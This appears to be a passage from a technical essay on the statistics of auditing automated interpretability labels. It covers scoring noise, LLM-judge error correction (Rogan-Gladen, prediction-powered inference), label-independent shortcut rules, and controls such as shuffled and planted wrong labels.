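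*Beyond Top Activations* reports that this method needs about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. When SigLIP recognised it almost perfectly, the average error with 180 images fell from 68% of the true correlation to 9%. When SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error stayed at about 27%.

The workers' mistakes added another source of noise. They were wrong on about 23% of judgements, so the researchers had several workers judge each image and combined their answers with Bayes' rule. If all workers have the same error rate η and make mistakes independently, then

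odds that the concept is present = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes answers − no answers)

With η at 23%, each extra yes multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Suppose the prior probability is 5%, and two workers say yes while one says no. A majority vote would count the concept as present, but the formula gives a probability of only 15%. Three yeses raise it to 66%. If SigLIP had put the prior at 90%, two yeses and a no would give 97%. Combining answers this way cut the ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3.

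Together, the two techniques cut the cost about 40-fold. The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two image models, with labels from five methods, or 1,000 labels in all. Three workers judged 180 images for each label, at $2.16 per label. The total was $2,160, compared with about $90,000 for uniform sampling and majority votes. Using SigLIP's guesses without any workers gave only about 15% more error than the human study.

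With SigLIP as the prior, the researchers expected each correlation to be off by about 20% of its value on average. That is accurate enough to compare five labelling methods, because errors on individual neurons largely average out. It is less adequate for an audit, where each label is judged separately. The best method's correlations averaged about 0.2, so with a pass mark of 0.2, a 20% error could easily cause a label to pass or fail wrongly.

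For a text model, the checker could use a small language model in place of SigLIP to find excerpts that a label might cover. This would be most useful for measuring recall, where finding these excerpts takes most of the effort. The study didn't test this on text.

### How much scores change when someone repeats them

For language models, van der Ben and colleagues went further than the repeated draws of example text mentioned earlier. They examined SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B with four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They then varied one part of the procedure at a time:

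- the text collection, which was the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub, with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each
- the random draw of examples that activate the feature
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the label, by paraphrasing it

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between features divided by the total variance. It is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time and 0 if a feature's score on one occasion doesn't help predict its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. They consider values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

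| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The top row matters most for an audit because only the draw of examples changed, while the features and text collection stayed the same. Purity scores were as unrepeatable as simulation scores. On most measures, the ten best features from two draws overlapped no more than chance would predict.

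Low values in the second row are easier to explain, because how well a label works can really differ between datasets. A feature that responds to code, for example, should score differently on Wikipedia. But rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which the researchers regard as similar general web text. Fuzzing has a separate problem, since its scores changed even when a label was reworded without changing its meaning.

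Across the four text collections, the average detection score for Pythia ranged from 0.655 to 0.688, while the average simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. An average can be steady even when individual scores vary, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the noise in the average of 250 scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.006.

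For the same reason, an auditor who wanted only the average precision of a collection would need very few inputs per label. Testing one random firing excerpt for each of 400 random labels would give an unbiased estimate, with a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points. But the auditor would learn almost nothing about which labels have low precision, or how many do.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that standard measures of text similarity between labels stayed high even when the scores varied widely, so checking that the explainer writes similar labels each time won't reveal unstable scores. They propose a "stability check", in which researchers repeat the scoring several times, changing one thing between runs, by default the random draw. A score passes if its intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the top features from different runs overlap at least twice as much as expected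 by chance. They also ask researchers to report the text collection, the method of choosing examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

The researchers used one scorer throughout and one layer of each model, with between 100 and 267 features per condition, and they don't claim that the results hold for other scorers, layers or SAEs. They tested whether the scores are repeatable, not whether the scores measure the right thing. A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the features are similar rather than that the noise is large. Even so, an auditor would have to repeat the scoring on the same labels before using one of these scores to judge a label.

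The probing sets were also small relative to the bounds above. A feature that fires in one of every 1,000 sequences would fire in about ten of the 10,000. Requiring ten activating examples per feature would have removed about half the features in the Apertus sample.

### How noise biases the error rate

Noise in the scores doesn't cancel out when the auditor compares each score with a pass mark and counts the failures. Suppose the true scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a label is wrong if its true score is below 0.70. Then 16% of the labels are wrong. If measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each score, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.10²), or 0.112, and 33% of them fall below 0.70.

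The estimate of p has doubled, although the average score is unchanged. The intraclass correlation in this example is 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.10²), or 0.2, close to what van der Ben and colleagues found for detection on Pythia when they changed only the draw. In a sample of 400 labels, about 131 would fail, but only about 38 of those would have true scores below 0.70. About 25 other bad labels would pass.

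Checking more labels would only narrow the interval around 33%. The direction of the bias depends on whether the mean true score is above or below the pass mark. If the mean true score were 0.65, 84% of the labels would be wrong, but the estimate from noisy scores would be 67%. In both cases, noise moves the estimate towards 50%.

Judging precision from a few excerpts has a similar effect. Suppose every label in a collection has a true precision of 0.8 and the pass mark is 0.7, so none is wrong. With ten firing excerpts per label, 12% of the labels would fail by chance. With 50 excerpts, 3% would fail, and with 185, fewer than 0.1%. An audit with ten excerpts per label could therefore easily find 28 failures in 400 labels even if no label was wrong.

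The most direct remedy is to use more inputs for each label, or to repeat the scoring with fresh draws and average the results. In the example with normal scores, averaging reduces the bias slowly:

| Independent scores averaged per label | Share below 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 16 | 19% |
| no noise | 16% |

An auditor who can't run 16 repeats can estimate the noise from two. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the covariance between the scores across labels estimates the variance of the true scores, here 0.0025. If the true scores are also normally distributed, the auditor can calculate that about 16% of them lie below 0.70. This corrects p but doesn't show which labels are wrong.

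The checker can also mark a label "undecided" if its confidence interval includes the pass mark. The auditor can then calculate the error rate twice, counting the undecided labels first as all right and then as all wrong, as with the labels that were too confusing to judge. If 10 of the 28 labels marked wrong in the invented audit and 30 of the 372 marked right were undecided, the error rate in the sample would range from 4.5% to 14.5%. If that range is too wide to be useful, the checker can test more excerpts for only those 40 labels.

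## What if the checker makes mistakes?

The 2.5-point margin in the invented audit was calculated as if all 400 verdicts were correct. But checkers make mistakes, and some are systematic, such as approving any label that sounds plausible. Using more excerpts per label reduces random mistakes but not systematic ones.

### Why more labels don't help

Suppose the checker is a language model that wrongly rejects 7% of good labels. Even if every label in GPT-2 XL were right, the checker would flag about 28 in a sample of 400, the same number as in the invented audit. Checking all 307,200 labels would remove the sampling error, but the result would still be about 7%, because every flag would be a false alarm.

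Two numbers describe how a checker errs. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of wrong labels that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of right labels that it passes. (Papers on model judges often treat "correct" as the positive case, which swaps the two names.) The share of labels it flags, q, is made up of wrong labels caught and right labels rejected:

q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

If 7% of labels are wrong (p), and the checker flags 80% of the wrong labels (Se = 0.80) and passes 95% of the right ones (Sp = 0.95), then it flags 5.6% + 4.65%, or about 10.3%, of all labels (q). Nearly half of those flags are false alarms, because right labels far outnumber wrong ones. For this checker, q equals the true error rate only when p is 20%, where false alarms and misses cancel out. q is too high when p is below 20% and too low when p is above it.

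In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with error rates of 30% and 10% on test sets of 1,000 items. The 95% intervals calculated from the raw judgements almost never contained the true value, except at a few values.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the flags the checker would raise if every label were right. The denominator allows for the errors the checker misses.

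If a checker with Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95 flags 12% of the labels, the corrected estimate is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. If the checker has Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.90, the same 12% gives 0.02/0.60, or 3.3%. For GPT-2 XL, these estimates correspond to about 28,700 and about 10,200 wrong labels.

When few labels are wrong, specificity affects the estimate much more than sensitivity does. In the first case, lowering specificity from 0.95 to 0.94 reduces the estimate from 9.3% to 8.1%. A ten-point drop in sensitivity, from 0.80 to 0.70, changes it by a similar amount, raising it to 10.8%.

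The formula can also give impossible results. If a checker with the second pair of values flagged 28 labels in 400, the estimate would be −5%. The auditor could report zero, but a result that far below zero suggests that the specificity figure is wrong for these labels.

### How uncertain the corrected estimate is

The auditor has to measure Se and Sp on a calibration set, a group of labels that people have already judged. Suppose it contains m₁ wrong labels and m₀ right ones, and the checker separately judges n random labels from the frame. A small error in q moves the estimate by 1/(Se + Sp − 1) times as much. For an error in Sp the multiplier is (1 − p)/(Se + Sp − 1), and for Se it is p/(Se + Sp − 1), in the opposite direction. Squaring these and adding the three variances gives

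Var(p̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here are the margins at 95% confidence for the 9.3% estimate:

| What the auditor has | Margin |
|---|---|
| Model checks 400 labels, Se and Sp known exactly | 4.2 points |
| Model checks 400 labels, Se and Sp measured on 100 wrong and 100 right labels | 6.8 points |
| Model checks all 307,200 labels, same calibration set | 5.3 points |
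| People check 200 random labels, no model | 4.0 points |

In the second row, the interval runs from about 3% to 16%. The last row uses as many human verdicts as the calibration set and gives a better result without any model. (The comparison is generous to the model, since people would have to check over 1,000 random labels to find 100 wrong ones.)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two model answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human verdicts alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they describe as easier. They also suggest dividing the calibration set unevenly between right and wrong labels. When p is low, most of the set should be right labels, because uncertainty about specificity then affects the corrected estimate most.

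Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, before relying on a corrected estimate. This quantity, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. The variance of the corrected estimate contains 1/J², so a weak checker can make the correction useless. Fiedler cites a 2003 result from epidemiology that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

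*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to carry this uncertainty into a published interval. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. For each of 10,000 bootstrap samples, they resampled the papers under review, drew new values of Se and Sp from binomial distributions, and applied the correction again. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 9%. If a label audit had the same range and flagged 7% of labels, every flag could be a false alarm.

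### Reusing a checker's error rates

Calibration takes a lot of human work, so an auditor may want to measure Se and Sp once and reuse them in every later audit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this can work even if the new set has a different share of wrong labels, as long as the checker still catches wrong labels and passes right ones at the same rates as before.

The checker's error rates may change when the explainer changes. Suppose a checker catches 80% of explainer A's wrong labels but only 60% of explainer B's, because B's wrong labels sound more convincing. For both explainers, it also wrongly flags 5% of correct labels (a specificity of 0.95). If 10% of A's labels and 12% of B's are wrong, the checker flags 12.5% of A's labels and 11.6% of B's. Correcting both results with the checker's rates for A gives estimated error rates of 10% for A and 8.8% for B, so the worse explainer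 appears to be better.

Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data from models answering questions in MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. In biology, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could put the whole interval for their difference on the wrong side of zero. In mathematics, the judges' accuracy varied less between the two models, and the correction worked better. An auditor who compares explainers therefore needs human verdicts on labels from each one.

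### A model checks every label and people check some

Instead of estimating Se and Sp separately, the auditor can measure the model's overall bias on the labels being audited. The model gives a verdict yᵢ on every label in the frame, and people give a verdict xᵢ on a simple random sample of n, with 1 meaning wrong in both cases. The difference estimator adds the average correction from the sample to the share that the model flags:

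p̂ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)

The first sum covers all N labels, and the second covers only the sample. On average, the second part equals p − q, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the model is. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses the same correction for opinion surveys, where an average of predictions alone "is not trustworthy by itself".

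Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) acknowledges that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator from survey sampling, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces that estimator to work from the 1970s.

Suppose a model flags 11% of all the labels in the invented audit as wrong. In the sample of 400 labels that people check, it flags 41, including 22 of the 28 that people mark wrong. The estimated error rate is 11% + (28 − 41)/400, or 7.75%.

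The margin depends on how much xᵢ − yᵢ varies. This difference is 0 when people and the model agree and 1 or −1 when they disagree, so its average square is the disagreement rate, d. Its variance is therefore d − (q − p)², disagreement less squared bias. With human verdicts alone the variance would be p(1 − p). Both are divided by n, so the model helps only if

d − (q − p)² < p(1 − p)

At p = 7%, the right-hand side is 6.5%. In the sample, people and the model disagree on 25 labels, or 6.25%, and subtracting the squared bias leaves 6.1%. The 307,200 model verdicts therefore shrink the margin only from 2.5 points to 2.4.

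A model that disagrees with people on 10% of labels makes the estimate worse at this error rate. Its bias can't exceed 10 points, so the left-hand side is at least 9%, and the margin grows to about 3 points. The model agrees with people on 90% of labels, which is less than the 93% a checker would get by passing every label without reading it.

### The tuned version

The auditor can reduce the damage from a weak model by giving its verdicts less weight. The tuned estimator, PPI++, is

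p̂ = x̄ + λ · (q − ȳ)

where x̄ and ȳ are the shares that people and the model mark wrong in the sample, and q is the share that the model flags in the whole frame. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(x, y)/Var(y), which leaves p(1 − p)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between human and model verdicts. Survey statisticians call this the generalized regression estimator.

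In the example, λ is 0.52 and r² is 0.38. The estimate becomes 7.4% with a margin of 2.0 points, as if people had checked about 650 labels instead of 400.

The next table compares the methods for three hypothetical checkers. In each case p is 7%, the model checks every label, and people check 400 labels chosen at random. Human verdicts alone would give a margin of 2.5 points.

| Se and Sp of the model | Disagreement with people | Rogan-Gladen | Difference estimator | Tuned |
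|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 1.6% | 1.4 points | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.80 and 0.95 | 6% | 3.1 points | 2.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.60 and 0.92 | 10% | 5.5 points | 3.1 points | 2.3 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the difference estimator varies less than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that tuning reduces the variance further. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena data, using 10% of 414 to 494 human votes as the calibration set. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with the difference estimator and 0.27 to 0.30 with tuning. But the 40 to 50 human votes used for calibration would give an interval only about 0.25 wide without any judge.

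*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a tuned estimate can be worse than human verdicts alone. The auditor has to estimate λ from the same small human sample, and errors in λ add variance. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.05 for 400 labels and 0.19 for 30. Right-or-wrong verdicts don't follow this formula exactly, but at p = 7% a sample of 30 would contain only about two wrong labels, far too few to estimate a correlation.

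The usual formula for the tuned interval also hides the problem, because it always gives a narrower interval than human verdicts alone, even when the true variance is larger. With 20 labelled examples from a protein dataset, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Their remedy is cross-fitting, in which the auditor uses each half of the human sample to set λ for the other half, then averages the two estimates. If people find no wrong labels, the tuned estimate and its estimated margin are both zero, so the auditor should use the exact upper limit from the human verdicts.

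An auditor who has the model's verdicts before drawing the human sample can reduce the margin of error further by sampling flagged and unflagged labels separately. With the middle checker in the table, about 55% of flagged labels are wrong, compared with 1.6% of the others. Neyman allocation would assign about 126 of the 400 human checks to the flagged labels, and the margin would fall to 1.6 points.

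### Checkers that don't need the label

A model can also score well because the test items reveal the answer. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs, the middle-token rule that Chen tested scored higher than the models that were given the labels (0.979 to 0.838), although that lead depends partly on how Chen reconstructed the marks. A rule that only counts the marked tokens, wherever they are, scored 0.969 on the same runs, because false items had 3.6 marked tokens on average and true ones had 1.9.

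The problem extends beyond one website. In the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline, every false item has a mark at the same position, so a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. In OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL, the five excerpts with the strongest activations come first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity only on those five had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 was not given the order of the excerpts.

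The published scores may still rank features correctly. Chen compared the stored excerpts with ordinary text cut at random positions, using one commercial model as the scorer. Across 49 features, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the shortcut changed the order. With so few features and one scorer, the test could have missed a modest reordering. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the excerpts also differed in length and in how many were inactive.

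Chen then shuffled the labels so that each feature had another feature's label. On the randomly cut text, the scorer's average correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, it fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were using the labels.

### Good scores from untrained networks

A label can be correct and usable by the checker even if the feature is of little interest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, they used Llama 3.1 70B to label and score 100 randomly chosen features.

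In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so no feature could respond consistently to a word. Scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the scorer was not simply approving everything.

Features of the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens. A random network still gives each word a consistent starting vector, which may be enough for an SAE to find a feature for it. The label "the word stop" could be correct for such a feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

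The overlap isn't universal. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random versions in their smaller models. They also cite a 2023 study where scores separated trained from random one-layer networks, and another where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. These results don't change p, which counts wrong labels regardless of what the network has learned. But anyone who cites a low p as evidence that the labels reveal learned concepts should run the same audit on a randomised copy.

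### Controls for an audit

An auditor can test the checker during the audit by mixing in items with known answers. The checker must not know which items these are, and they don't count towards p.

Shuffled labels are the easiest wrong labels to make. If the auditor adds 40 of them and the checker flags them all, then with 95% confidence the checker catches at least 93% of such obvious errors. The replacement labels should come from unrelated families, since a near-duplicate's label might be right.

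Real errors are usually subtler than shuffled labels, so the auditor also needs to plant errors of the kinds that explainers make. These could include a label broadened from "2000" to "2000 and 2001", one narrowed to a single meaning, or one that says "minor changes" for a neuron that also fires on major ones. Suppose a checker with a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of the labels being audited. In tests with planted errors, it catches 95% of shuffled labels but only 50% of labels that are too broad. If the auditor uses 95% as the sensitivity, the corrected error rate is 7.8%. If most real errors are labels that are too broad, the true rate is closer to 15.6%.

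To measure specificity, the auditor needs labels that people have confirmed as right. Planted errors don't provide these, but a random sample of labels checked by people contains plenty. With 372 right labels and 28 wrong ones, the auditor could measure a specificity of 0.95 to within about 2 percentage points, but a sensitivity of 0.80 only to within about 15.

The auditor should also run rules that ignore the label on the checker's test items, using features such as the number, position or order of marks, and report the best score beside the checker's. Chen proves that the balanced accuracy of a rule that uses only the marks can't exceed (1 + T)/2, where T is the total variation distance between the mark patterns on true and false items. T is 0 if the patterns have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Drawing the marks for false items from the same distribution as the true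 ones would therefore limit every such rule to a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test set with it.

If a model does the checking, it makes sense to choose one from a different model family than the explainer. A model that mistakes a coincidence for a pattern when writing a label may well make the same mistake when checking it. However, the evidence that sharing a family matters is weak. In Fiedler's biology test, a Gemma judge was much less accurate on answers from an older Gemma model than on Qwen's, but the Mistral judge was too. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text. Having people check a random sample of labels is the stronger protection, because it reveals errors that the explainer and checker share.

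People make mistakes too, so at least two people should judge each label in the human sample independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If each person picks 28 of 400 labels at random to mark as wrong, they will agree on about 87% of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If they agree on 95% of the labels, kappa is (0.95 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.62.

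In that case, both people marked the same 18 labels wrong, and each marked another 10 that the other had passed. A third person can settle some of these 20 disputes by applying the written rule. If the rule settles none of them, the auditor can report that between 4.5% and 9.5% of the sampled labels are wrong, depending on whether one objection is enough to count a label as wrong, and calculate an interval for each figure.
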